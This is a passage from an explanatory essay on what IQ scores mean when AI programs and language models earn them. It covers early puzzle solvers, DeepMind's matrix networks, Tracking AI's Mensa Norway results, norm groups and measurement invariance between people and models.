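The program's overall average is somewhat inflated because eight of the twelve tests are by the psychologist Hans Eysenck. The program averages about 106 on those but only 78 on the other four. Sanghi and Dowe explain that it does well on tests with a lot of mathematics and pattern recognition, and badly on tests that need general knowledge or language understanding. Its scores on some pairs of tests differ by more than 50 points, which would be very unusual for a person.

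Even so, the program scored 95 or more on nine tests, and an average person can do vastly more than continue number series and complete words. This gives an argument against the premise:

1. If an average IQ score were enough to show that a test taker can reason about as well as an average person, every test taker with that score could do so.
2. Sanghi's program got an average score on several IQ tests.
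3. The program can't plan, follow an argument or do anything else that calls for general reasoning.
4. So an average IQ score is not enough to show that a test taker can reason about as well as an average person.

The argument is valid, and its premises are hard to deny. Rewriting the questions for the program does little to weaken the argument, because this mostly helped it with reading, and a better program could have done the rewriting itself.

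A score can still be good evidence of reasoning in people, just as a passport is good evidence of citizenship even though some passports are forged. The argument also concerns only reasoning in the wide sense, so someone who thinks that ANALOGY finds relations can consistently say that its score reflects narrow reasoning.

### Whether machines should take IQ tests

One response is to give machines more tests. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, Bringsjord and Schimanski (2003) proposed defining the whole field of AI by such tests, an approach they called psychometric AI. It would aim to build systems that do at least solidly on all established and validated tests of intelligence and mental ability. They agreed that geometric analogies alone are too narrow. Their definition also covers tests of creativity, such as naming unusual uses for tin cans, and general questions, such as why car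 tyres are made of rubber.

Sanghi's program would fail that standard immediately. But Bringsjord and Schimanski also recommended tackling the tests one at a time. Their robot PERI could arrange coloured blocks to match a design, a task from a standard IQ test, after they had written a method for block puzzles. A team could go on to write a separate method for every test. The finished system would have scores on a very wide range of tests, but might be unable to solve one that nobody had prepared it for.

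The psychologist Douglas Detterman (2011), in *A challenge to Watson*, tried to rule out this kind of preparation. IBM's program Watson had just won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and Detterman offered to have experts build a unique set of tests to measure a computer's IQ. At the easier of the challenge's two levels, programmers could supply data and methods for organising it after the fact. At the harder level, they had to supply all the methods before the data, and the computer had to organise the information itself, as people do.

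Detterman doubted that anyone would take up the challenge soon. In *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) replied that Sanghi had already done so, at least at the easier level, with a program written as a student project worth a quarter of a semester's work. They agreed that IQ tests are a better guide to machine intelligence than chess or quiz shows, but conceded that psychologists could easily put together a test that the program would fail.

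They objected that someone would improve the program, the psychologists would then need harder items, and the test would gradually fill up with items that machines couldn't solve yet. It would then work like a CAPTCHA, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated visitors. A CAPTCHA separates people from programs but measures very little of a person's intelligence. This is a good objection to choosing items because machines fail them, but it is weaker against a test that psychologists fix in advance and don't revise every time a machine passes.

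Dowe and Hernández-Orallo reported a more damaging result on the C-test, which Hernández-Orallo had helped to write in the 1990s. Its items are series, and their difficulty is calculated mathematically rather than from how many people get them wrong. Roughly, an item is harder if the shortest computer program that produces the series is longer. People's C-test results correlated strongly with their IQ scores, so the test seemed to measure something important. Yet Sanghi's small program did slightly better on it than people did. The test's correlation with IQ and its precise measure of difficulty did not stop a program that could do almost nothing else from scoring well.

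They concluded that testers need universal tests, valid for people, animals and machines of any kind. Researchers call the wider project universal psychometrics. The idea is attractive because someone testing an unknown machine can't assume that it sees, reads or remembers as people do. But making the tests universal does not by itself solve the problem. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo reported that in early trials, some simple algorithms still beat people on varied, randomly generated tasks that the algorithms had not seen before.

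A few years later, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, in *Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems*, summarised a 2016 survey of about thirty programs that take intelligence tests. Half had appeared since 2011. Some researchers wanted to build better AI. Others wanted to understand how people solve the items, and a narrow program was often enough for that. Very few could take more than one kind of test.

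The survey also describes an easy way to handle many kinds of puzzle, called the "big switch", in which a small program recognises the type of puzzle and passes it to a specialised solver. Sanghi's keyword search is a simple example. To make this harder, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues want tests to draw on many kinds of problem, present them in different ways, and use generators that keep producing new items. They also want new kinds of problem, such as combinations of existing ones, because specialised solvers for these are unlikely to exist.

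### Networks trained on a million matrices

People wrote at least part of the method in all these programs. A neural network instead has adjustable numbers, which are changed during training to improve its answers. If nobody writes the rules into the network, a high score might seem better evidence that it has learned to reason.

Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018) tested this at DeepMind in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*. They wrote a program that generated 1.2 million matrix puzzles for training. Each puzzle has eight answer options, so random guessing would get 12.5% right. Each matrix follows up to four rules, and each rule combines a relation, a kind of object and a feature. For example, the colour of the shapes might get steadily darker along the row.

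Standard image-recognition networks did poorly. The best network, which they designed to compare the cells of the matrix in pairs, got 62.6% of new items right when those items were of the same kinds as in training. Without irrelevant variation in the figures, it got 78.3%. The generator then let Barrett and colleagues hold back particular kinds of item from training and see what the network did with them:

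| What was new in the test items | New items of the trained kinds | Test items |
|---|---|---|
| No new kind of content | 63.0% | 62.6% |
| Sizes or shades between those used in training | 79.0% | 64.4% |
| New pairs of familiar rules | 63.9% | 41.9% |
| New combinations of relation, object and feature | 63.4% | 19.0% |
| Rules about the colour of shapes | 59.1% | 12.5% |
| Sizes or shades outside the range used in training | 69.3% | 17.2% |

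The rows differ in difficulty, so the useful comparison is between the two figures in each row. The network did fairly well on values between those it had trained on. When it was trained on only the lower half of the sizes and shades and tested on the upper half, its score fell from 69.3% to 17.2%, although the rules were the same. It also scored at chance on rules about the colour of shapes, even though it had trained on rules about the colour of lines.

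Training the network to name the rules behind its answers widened the gap between its scores on familiar and unfamiliar items. In the sizes-and-shades experiment, its score on familiar items rose from 69.3% to 93.6%, while its score outside the trained range fell from 17.2% to 15.5%. A tester who saw only the 93.6% could easily think that the network had learned the rules in general.

Barrett and colleagues suggest that the network may have failed to perceive values outside the range it knew, so the rules may not have been the problem. Whichever step failed, the network's good score depended on a close match between test and training. The study also had no proper human comparison. In informal trials, people with a lot of experience of such tests scored above 80%, while newcomers often failed to answer all the questions.

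These networks are small and old by today's standards. *Slot Abstractors* (2024) tests a later design on the same set of puzzles, including the seven kinds of unfamiliar item. We can't tell from the 2018 results how a current language model would do. But every item was new to the network, including those in the first row of the table, so the results do show that practice on the format can raise scores even on a test with entirely new items.

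### Why a general-purpose model may be different

Someone who gives an IQ test to GPT-5.6 can reply that this argument doesn't apply to it. The argument assumes that the program can do nothing but puzzles, which was true of ANALOGY, Sanghi's program and the DeepMind network, but a language model also writes code, summarises contracts and answers questions about medicine.

A language model can read an ordinary instruction and try a puzzle its developers never specified, which is another difference in the reply's favour. A small change of wording could stop Sanghi's program altogether. Yang and Kunda (2023), in *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices*, note that AI systems need someone to define the problem format clearly, which is why researchers mostly gave them tests with a single format.

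It would be a mistake, though, to infer from a model's breadth that it solves matrices by general reasoning.

 

A developer could add a million generated matrices to the model's other training data, which would give it a specialised skill much like the DeepMind network's alongside its other skills. Such puzzles are easy to get, since Barrett and colleagues made theirs freely available. The result would resemble the big switch, except that training, rather than a programmer, would have produced the specialised solver.

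The reply therefore needs evidence that the model was not trained on the format. Using unpublished puzzles rules out memorised answers, but not training on thousands of similar puzzles. The developer would have to say whether the training data included matrix puzzles, including any generated by a program, and roughly how many. Outsiders usually can't check this.

The requirement can't be absolute, because a model that has read much of the internet will have come across some IQ puzzles, as have many people. It matters how much of the score comes from practice. Barrett and colleagues point out that too much preparation can invalidate these tests even for people, because test takers learn tricks that work only on the tests. *Defining Intelligence* makes a related distinction and concludes that the evidence so far favours speaking of artificial achievement and expertise rather than artificial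 intelligence.

Researchers without access to the training data can still collect indirect evidence. They can invent a new kind of puzzle after the model's training ends, or use familiar rules with unusual figures and values, as in the DeepMind experiment. They can also apply Cronbach and Meehl's coaching test to a model whose training they control. If practice on matrices raises only its matrix score, a high matrix score from a model with an unknown training history is weak evidence of general reasoning.

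## What an IQ score means when a model earns it

A model's IQ score, like a person's, starts as a count of right answers. But someone has to decide how to show the puzzles to the model, how many attempts to count and which people to compare it with. Most of the scores in the news come from Tracking AI, a website run by the American journalist Maxim Lott, so they depend on its method.

### How Tracking AI tests a model

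Lott gives the public Mensa Norway test to more than 30 models every week and reports the average of each model's last seven runs, according to 网易. The test, *IQ Test*, offers six answers to each puzzle, gives one point for each right answer and does not deduct points for wrong ones. Mensa Norway warns that the test is no substitute for a professional one.

These puzzles are online, so a model may have been trained on them. Lott therefore keeps a second test offline. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* describes how Lott used it in 2024 to check a high score by OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, which still outscored other models on the offline test.

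The second test has 100 pattern-recognition questions, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*, but sources don't quite agree on how hard it is. SupportPlan's *AI took a huge leap in IQ* reports that it was meant to be as difficult as the Mensa test, while CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* calls it harder. This matters because the same number of right answers should earn a higher IQ on a harder test.

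News reports can also misdescribe the method. CryptoSlate's article on o3 says the models chose between "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree", which makes no sense for a matrix puzzle. Those answer options probably come from a political quiz that Tracking AI also runs.

Some models get the puzzles as pictures and others get them in words. In *AIs ranked by IQ* (2024), Lott explains the choice to use words. GPT-4 failed matrix tests given as pictures, but in its written answers it sometimes applied the right logic to a misread image. Lott then described all 35 Mensa puzzles precisely enough that a smart blind person could draw them. GPT-4 took this version twice and averaged 13 correct answers.

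A description of this kind can make a puzzle easier. Suppose a puzzle shows a dot that moves around the corners of a square, among other shapes. A description of the row might read "dot in the top left corner, dot in the top right corner, dot in the bottom right corner". The writer has already picked out the dot as a separate object and named its positions consistently. People who see the drawing have to do that themselves, and in the study by Carpenter and colleagues, grouping the figures wrongly caused most of the errors on items with misleading drawings. Words can also make a puzzle harder, because a symmetry that people see at a glance may take a paragraph to describe, and the reader then has to reconstruct it.

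### From 35 puzzles to an IQ

On the Mensa Norway test, 13 right answers give an IQ of 85, the lowest it reports. Lott noticed that each item near that level was worth three points and carried on downwards at the same rate to score the weaker models. At the other end, 网易 reports that 34 right answers give 148 and all 35 give 151. One formula fits all these numbers:

IQ = 46 + 3 × number of right answers

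This is the usual IQ formula for a norm group that gets 18 items right on average, with a standard deviation of 5. So a person with 18 right answers has an IQ of 100, and a model with an IQ of 136 got 30 right.

The formula also gives the expected score for guessing. With six options per item, a random guesser averages 35 ÷ 6, or about 5.8, right answers, which converts to an IQ of 63.5, the baseline Lott reports. In June 2025, the blog Mr Branding (2025) listed the picture versions of GPT-4o and Grok 3 at 63 and 62, about what a program would get by picking answers without looking at the puzzles. The blog commented that such scores in a person would reflect severe limitations in pattern recognition and logic. The scores show that these models could do almost nothing with the pictures, but they don't show how the models reason once they know what a picture contains.

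### Why one puzzle matters so much at the top

Near the maximum, each extra right answer makes a score look far more exceptional:

| Right answers | IQ | How rare a score at least this high would be among people |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 136 | 1 in 120 |
| 33 | 145 | 1 in 740 |
| 34 | 148 | 1 in 1,500 |
| 35 | 151 | 1 in 3,000 |

The score that one person in 740 reaches and the score that one in 3,000 reaches are two puzzles apart. The scores in the last two rows are above the highest that Mensa Norway reports to people, and their rarities are calculated by assuming that scores this high still follow the bell curve.

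In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and the picture version of GPT-6 Astra scored 151, with no mistakes in their last seven runs. Almost every model solves the first ten items, but NetEase reports that only five had solved item 35 and only two had solved item 33. The ranking of the best models therefore depends on a few hard items.

A perfect score is also less precise than it looks. A model that can solve 95% of all puzzles of this kind would get about 33 right on an average set of 35, for an IQ of about 146. But there is a 17% chance (0.95^35) that it can solve every puzzle in a given set, which would give it an IQ of 151. Testing it on another 35 puzzles would make the estimate more precise, but running the same set seven times doesn't, because the puzzles are the same each time.

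People who test the very gifted have long had this problem. *Uncommonly Difficult IQ Tests* describes the Mega Test, which has 48 items so hard that 10 right answers correspond to an IQ of 133, and an estimated ceiling above 190. More than 150 members of high-IQ societies took it before a magazine published it, since an ordinary sample would contain hardly anyone who could do the hard items. A harder test would give the best models room to score higher, but its scale would depend on a small and unusual group of people.

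### What an average of seven runs hides

Averaging is sensible because a language model can give different answers to the same question. It also explains scores that no single run could produce. In April 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro had an IQ of 150 on the public test, which by the formula would take 34.7 right answers out of 35. That is consistent with two or three mistakes among the 245 answers in seven runs.

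Even averaged scores vary. OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on the public test in April 2025. In June, Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025) put it at 135 and Mr Branding at 133. That is a difference of one right answer per run, and the model had presumably not got worse at puzzles. A gap of two or three points between two models therefore means little. CryptoSlate pointed out that Tracking AI published no standard deviation or error margin with its scores in 2025, so readers cannot see how much the seven runs differ.

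The spread between runs also matters. A model that gets 30 items right every time and a model that swings between 25 and 35 can both average an IQ score of 136, but only the first is dependable. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested models on 544 simple questions in groups of four related versions. The five best models got 96% to 98% right when each answer counted separately, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and related versions. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model would probably want to know the lower figure.

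### Words against pictures

In 2025, models did much better with puzzles in words than with the same puzzles as pictures. By 2026, the gap had almost gone:

| Model | Date | Test | Words | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 Pro | April 2025 | Public | 122 | 86 |
| o1 Pro | April 2025 | Unpublished | 107 | 97 |
| o3 | June 2025 | Public | 133 | 86 |
| Claude 4 Opus | June 2025 | Public | 118 | 80 |
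| GPT-5.4 Pro | April 2026 | Public | 150 | 145 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Unpublished | 136 | 136 |

The o1 Pro figures come from CryptoSlate, and the June 2025 figures come from Mr Branding. Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026) gives the picture score for GPT-5.4 Pro, and ETtoday gives both scores for GPT-5.6 Sol.

In June 2025, o3 solved about 29 puzzles when they were described in words and 13 when they were shown as pictures. Those scores correspond to IQs of 133 and 86, and a headline could have correctly reported either. The score in words is more useful for judging whether the model can find a rule, as long as the description doesn't give the rule away. The picture score is fairer for comparing the model with people, because the people in the norm group saw pictures.

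CryptoSlate suggests that training a model on images may make its reasoning less efficient. Lott's observation about GPT-4 suggests a simpler explanation, that the models often couldn't make out what was in the cells. CryptoSlate also says o3 broke the trend because it reads images so well, but two months later its picture version scored 47 points below its text version.

The 2026 scores don't show that models now see as well as people, because matrix puzzles use clean drawings of simple shapes. One question in the test by Kelly and colleagues uses a photograph-like scene, in which models have to count the mugs in front that have no steam rising from them. Several models got it wrong, and 73% of all wrong answers in the study involved visual perception.

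### Public against unpublished puzzles

Most models score lower on the unpublished test than on the public one. In April 2025, o3 scored 136 on the public test and 116 on the unpublished one. GPT-4o scored 95 and 64, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had a smaller gap, with 106 and 97. CryptoSlate, which reported these figures, mentions familiarity with the public test's questions as one possible cause.

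Another possible cause is the conversion to IQ. If the unpublished items are harder than the Mensa items but Lott scores them on a similar scale, every model will score lower on them, even one trained on neither test. The picture version of o1 Pro scored higher on the unpublished test (97) than on the public one (86), so the tests must differ in more than whether the models were trained on the items. To separate the causes, Lott could give both tests to the same few hundred people. If they also scored lower on the unpublished one, the conversion would need correcting.

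GPT-5.6's score of 136 in July 2026 was the first above 130 on the unpublished test, but only some versions of the model got it. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra and the picture version all scored 136, while ETtoday places GPT-5.6 Luna Max between 117 and 123. The identical averages are odd. Those versions may miss the same items, or 136 may be near the test's maximum, in which case a better model would also get 136.

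GPT-5.6 Sol scored 145 on the public test, nine points more than on the unpublished one. That gap is less than half the size of o3's, partly because GPT-5.6 had little room to score higher on the public test.

### The people behind the number

An IQ score is only as good as the norm group behind it. Mensa Norway states that 100 is the population average but doesn't describe the people whose results it used to set that average. If they were mostly visitors to its website, they chose to take an IQ test for fun and may well be better at puzzles than the general population.

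Suppose the website's visitors get 18 items right on average, while the whole population would get 16. With the same standard deviation of 5, a model that gets 30 right has an IQ of 136 compared with the visitors, but 142 compared with the population. If many visitors click through the test without trying, the model's IQ is too high instead.

Online samples can be strange in ways that are hard to correct. Astral Codex Ten's *The Mystery Of Internet Survey IQs* reports two surveys with average self-reported IQs of 138 and 130. About 1 person in 200 has an IQ of at least 138. The second survey used paid online workers, who should have been about average, but they also reported high scores on the SAT, the American college admission test.

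The test conditions differ too. People have 25 minutes for 35 puzzles, or about 43 seconds each. The students in the study by Carpenter and colleagues needed close to 24 seconds per rule on matrix items with three rules, so a person can easily run out of time on puzzles they could have solved. If the norm group had an hour, it would get more items right, and a model with 30 right answers would have a lower IQ. The equivalent limit for a model isn't obvious, because a model may finish in a few seconds but can write out more working in that time than a person could in 25 minutes.

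It is also unclear what counts as one test taker. In a study by Abdelkarim and colleagues, one AI system answered a question, a second criticised the answer, a third suggested a revision, and the first then tried again. PsyPost reports that the choice of systems for these roles completely changed the scores. Such help would be against the rules for a person, but it can be a good way to get better answers from AI systems. The resulting IQ belongs to the whole arrangement rather than to any one system. Likewise, if a model can write and run its own programs, or search the web for the answers to a public test, its score belongs to the model and its tools together.

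### Percentiles in the news

Reporters like to convert an IQ score into the percentage of people who score lower, and they often get it slightly wrong. CryptoSlate put o3's score of 136 above about 98% of people, but on the bell curve it is above 99.2%. An IQ of about 130, the usual threshold for joining Mensa, is above 98%. In July 2026, iFeng's *GPT-5.6智商首破130天才线！比99%人类聪明* claimed that only about 1% of people reach 130, but the true share is 2.3%.

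A bigger mistake than these slips is to treat a correct percentile as a comparison of minds. When GPT-5.4 Pro reached 150, CryptoSlate wrote that it had scored higher than 99.96% of all people and mentioned Albert Einstein and Richard Feynman. The percentage is correct for an IQ of 150 on a bell curve, but it describes only where a person with about 34.7 right answers would rank if the curve held that far up, and the test stops at 145 for people.

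### One number for an uneven set of abilities

A single total can also hide large differences in scores between kinds of task. Psychologists normally deal with this by giving a professional test with several parts, whose results they can compare. The Wechsler scales, the best-known test of this type for adults, have separate parts for areas such as vocabulary, general knowledge and visual puzzles.

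In early 2023, a Finnish psychologist gave ChatGPT the verbal parts of an IQ test. The non-verbal parts were impossible to give because ChatGPT had no eyes, ears or hands. Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered* explains how the scoring works. For example, defining a gadget as a thing like a phone gets one point, while defining it as a small device for a specific task gets two. ChatGPT did very well on vocabulary and got the highest possible scores on general knowledge and on finding what two things have in common, for a verbal IQ of 155. But according to 网易, it couldn't answer a riddle asking for the first name of the father of Sebastian's children.

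A year later, GPT-4 scored 85 on Lott's matrix puzzles, even though the puzzles were described in words. Averaging this with the earlier 155 gives 120, which would misdescribe a system that has a vast vocabulary but struggles with simple patterns. The gap is only a rough guide because the scores come from different tests and perhaps different versions of the model, but a 70-point gap would be extraordinary in a person.

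The Wechsler scores are based on a much better norm group than online quiz scores are. But vocabulary is better evidence of general ability in people than in language models, because a person with a huge vocabulary must have picked up words quickly from limited reading and conversation.

Different settings of one system can also have different strengths. PsyPost reports that Abdelkarim and colleagues tested a chatbot in three modes. The mode with the highest total score was especially good at analogies and tasks that require flexible thinking. The precise mode had a slightly lower total but was excellent at strict logical sequences, and the balanced mode did worst overall. Someone who needed help with logical sequences would choose the wrong mode by looking only at the total.

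In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the idea that AI systems progress along a single line from less to more intelligent. They expect AI to combine superhuman abilities in some areas with subhuman ones in others, in patterns we don't see in people. If they are right, even a perfectly normed IQ would summarize a model poorly. A list of separate scores would be more useful and just as easy to publish.

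Combining more tests doesn't automatically solve this. The AI IQ site, which appeared in 2026, converts a model's results on existing AI benchmarks into IQs using hand-set curves. These benchmarks cover more abilities than 35 matrix puzzles do. But the curves replace a norm group, so the final number depends on somebody's opinion of what IQ a score of, say, 70% on a programming benchmark would indicate in a person.

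### What the scores are still good for

Most of these problems concern the comparison with people. They matter much less to someone who wants to compare models with each other. Lott's public test has had the same 35 puzzles throughout, and the number of right answers has risen steadily:

| Date | Model | IQ on the public test | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | GPT-4 | 85 | 13 |
| September 2024 | o1 | 121 | 25 |
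| April 2025 | o3 | 136 | 30 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 147 | about 34 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 150 | about 35 |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 151 | 35 |

The score for GPT-5.2 Pro comes from *IQ of AI* (Dogra, 2025). Models can be compared without a norm group, since 30 right answers are more than 13, and their order would stay the same if Lott set the average IQ at 40 instead of 100. Models give far more right answers than they did two years ago, whatever the reason, and scores on the unpublished test have also risen, from 116 for o3 to 136 for GPT-5.6. Lott can also test a new model within days of its release.

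The table is a worse guide to how fast models improve. The best score rose by about 20 points in the six months before September 2024, by 15 in the next seven months, and by 14, from 136 to 150, in the year to April 2026. CryptoSlate took the last rise as a sign of acceleration, though the score was rising more slowly than before. Concluding that progress slowed would be just as misleading, because a model at 136 can gain only 15 more points however much it improves.

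An index without a fixed maximum avoids this. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number, scaled so that GPT-5 scores 150. The numbers look like IQs but aren't based on a human average. GPT-5.2 Pro scores 155, GPT-5.4 Pro scores 159 and GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, scores 162, so the index kept rising while the Mensa scores reached their limit. Epoch AI also publishes a range for each estimate. The ranges for GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 overlap almost completely, so the difference of less than one point between their scores means little.

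## Whether the items measure the same thing in people and in models

An IQ score depends on how many items a test taker gets right, not which ones. This usually matters little with people, because two people with the same total have mostly solved the same items, the easier ones. A model could get the same IQ as a person by solving quite different items.

### Two ways to get one item right

In 1960, the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a formula for the chance that a test taker solves an item:

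P = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ))

Here θ is the test taker's ability and δ is the item's difficulty, on the same scale. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%. A person with an ability of 0 has these chances on three items:

| Item | Difficulty | Chance of solving it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | −2 | 88% |
| Medium | 0 | 50% |
| Hard | 2 | 12% |

Suppose this person gets exactly one item right. The chance of solving only the easy item is 0.88 × 0.50 × 0.88, or about 0.39. The chance of solving only the hard one is 0.12 × 0.50 × 0.12, or about 0.007. Solving only the easy item is therefore about 55 times as likely (exactly e^4). This ratio is the same for strong and weak test takers because θ cancels out. Among people with one right answer, 87% solved the easy item and fewer than 2% solved the hard one. If Rasch's formula holds, knowing which items a person solved adds nothing to the estimate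 of their ability beyond how many they solved, so testers can just count right answers.

A hypothetical model with the difficulties reversed would solve the hard item 88% of the time and the easy one 12% of the time. Like the person, it would average 1.5 right answers out of three. If the tester replaces the easy item with a second hard one, the person's average falls to 0.74, but the person's estimated ability stays around 0 because the formula allows for the harder items. The model's average rises to 2.26, which is what a person with an ability of about 2.7 would get. The model hasn't changed, so its estimated ability depends on which items the tester picked.

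### The exact condition

Measurement invariance is the property that test takers with the same level of the construct have the same chances of each result, whichever group they belong to. The psychologist William Meredith defined it in 1993:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

X stands for the results on the test, ξ (the Greek letter xi) for the construct, such as reasoning ability, and g for the group. F is the distribution of the results, or how likely each one is. Once we know how well a test-taker reasons, learning which group they belong to shouldn't change the results we expect. The imaginary model breaks this condition, because a person of the same ability has an 88% chance of solving the easy item and the model has a 12% chance. The condition still allows groups to differ in average ability.

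To find out where invariance fails, psychologists often use an equation for the score on each item or part of a test:

X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

The intercept α_i is the average score of test takers whose ξ is 0. The loading λ_i is how much the score rises when ξ goes up by one. Everything else that affects the score, such as luck, goes into ε_i.

Suppose a set of matrix puzzles is worth ten points, and reasoning ability (ξ) is measured in standard deviations from the human average. In people, the intercept is 5 and the loading is 2, so an average person scores 5 points and someone one standard deviation above average scores 7. If practice on such puzzles has raised the intercept for models to 7, a model that reasons only as well as an average person will also score 7, and applying the human equation will give it an IQ of 115.

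If models instead have an intercept of 5 but a loading of 0.5, a model has to be four standard deviations above the human average to get 7 points. Using the human equation would greatly underestimate that model, and small score differences between models would mostly reflect ε_i.

To test for invariance, researchers give the same items to a large sample from each group, estimate the loadings and intercepts separately for each group, and check whether the estimates differ by more than chance would explain. A tester can compare a model's level with a person's only if both the loadings and the intercepts match.

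### The case against reading human traits into model scores

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* relies heavily on the requirement that test items measure the same thing in people and in models. Sühr and colleagues compare giving a language model a human test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. A reading of 0 would not mean that the robot was dead. They think that treating a model's score on a human test as strong evidence of a human trait mistakes what kind of thing a model is.

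Part of their argument is that publishers choose and score items using answers from a particular group, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89. No language model belongs to that group, so the loadings may not carry over. The construct may not carry over either, because psychologists developed ideas such as extraversion to describe differences between people, who have bodies and social lives, and models may differ from each other in other ways.

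Sühr and colleagues also object that many studies look for results that would probably appear anyway. On one personality questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 5, people's average scores on the five traits lie between 2.89 and 3.66. Because some statements describe a trait and others describe its opposite, a program that gives every statement the same answer scores near 3, which looks fairly normal for a person.

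This last complaint is much weaker against puzzle tests. Random guessing on the Mensa Norway test gives an IQ of about 63, so no such trick will produce a score of 136. It is also easier to see how a model could find a rule in a grid than how it could be extraverted. But the problem with populations applies equally to puzzles.

The paper's worked example is about personality, not reasoning. It uses the statement "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which should reflect open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, the statement's loading on that trait was 0.60. Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 the questionnaire 100 times and found a loading of 0.25. Squaring the loadings gives the share of the variation in answers that open-mindedness explains, which is 36% in people and about 6% in GPT-4.

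That is a big difference, but one sample contains 470 different people and the other contains 100 runs of a single model. If one person filled in the questionnaire 100 times, the small changes in their answers wouldn't tell us much about the structure of personality either. Sühr and colleagues accept that treating one model as a population is disputable.

*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reports that other studies of personality questionnaires also found a poor fit between models' answers and the structure found in people's answers. It also describes a method that infers a model's values from its free-form writing, and this method largely reproduced the structure psychologists expect. The questionnaire format may therefore cause some of the mismatch. These findings concern personality and values, so they don't settle whether reasoning puzzles measure the same thing in people and in models.

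### Which items models find hard

The most direct evidence on matrix puzzles comes from *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026), which compared models that accept pictures with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The six tasks included matrix puzzles, mental rotation, mathematics and vocabulary. Each model answered every item at least ten times, with the answer options in a new order each time. Tan and colleagues estimated how hard each item was for the children, mostly with a version of Rasch's formula that allows for guessing, and checked whether the models failed the same items.

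Within each task, the correlations between children's and models' performance were mostly positive but small, and slightly higher for larger models. In mathematics, children had particular trouble with multiplication and fractions, while the models had the most trouble counting things in pictures. Tan and colleagues suggest that items may work differently in models and people, especially in reasoning tasks.

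Some of the mismatch could be noise. The models were close to chance on mental rotation, so luck largely determined which of those items they got right. Even the best models did poorly on the children's matrices. This is surprising because Tracking AI reported an IQ of 145 for the picture version of GPT-5.4 Pro in April 2026. But Tan and colleagues tested different models, shrank the pictures, and limited the commercial models to 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer. A reasoning model can use that many on a single puzzle, so the limit may have made some items look harder than they were.

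School tests give similarly mixed results. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, gave 18 models 1,053 multiple-choice items on reading, US history and economics. They compared the probability each model assigned to the right answer with the share of students who chose it. Agreement was highest on one set of reading items for learners of English, where correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.56. On some history items for fourth-graders, several models assigned a higher probability to the right answer when fewer children answered correctly. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) likewise summarizes the research as showing that models can preserve much of the human order of difficulty, but that how much they preserve varies widely between subjects and tests.

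Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, applied Rasch's formula to the results of more than 4,300 language models on each of six benchmarks to work out which items are hard for models. They compared this difficulty with signs that an item is hard for people, such as its school grade, experts' ratings or the number of steps in the solution. Most of the correlations were weak or absent. The number of steps correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 in one set of mathematics problems, but at −0.08 in another.

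This is less damning than it looks, because the number of steps only roughly predicts how many people would get a problem wrong. A better comparison would use people's results on the same items, as Tan and colleagues did.

The Mensa Norway puzzles that few models have solved come near the end of the test. If the puzzles also get harder for people towards the end, as they do in many matrix tests, then the order of difficulty is at least roughly the same for people and models. This is weak evidence, and a closer comparison would need the percentage of people who solve each item.

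### How much work an item takes

Reasoning models resemble people more closely in how much effort different problems take. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* describes a study in which Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues gave people and reasoning models seven kinds of problem, then compared the people's times with the number of tokens in the models' working. The models used more tokens on problems that took people longer. For both, arithmetic took the least effort and the ARC grid puzzles took the most.

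Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, put the average correlation between people's times and the models' effort in that study at 0.57 within a kind of problem and 0.97 across kinds. The near-perfect 0.97 comes from only seven points. The 0.57 means that people's times account for roughly a third of the variation in the models' effort. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) gives a range from 0.34 to 0.89 for individual tasks.

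*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) uses problems that call for the best explanation of some facts. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B wrote more on the items that people found slow, even after a statistical correction for item length. The correction is needed because long questions take people longer to read and could also make models write more. In this study, longer items took people much more time, with a correlation of 0.67.

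Hu and Wang found a more specific similarity between people and a model. People take longer over sums that involve carrying a digit when the sums are written in numerals, but not reliably when they are written in words. GPT-OSS-120B also wrote more working for numeral sums that involved a carry. This is hard to explain if, as some critics suspect, the model writes a lot whatever the problem.

These findings make it more plausible that reasoning models and people find the same items hard. They don't establish invariance, because a model can work longest on the same items as a person and still have a different chance of solving them. One critic whom Hu and Wang discuss argues that similar patterns of behaviour don't show a shared mechanism.

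### Which scores rise and fall together

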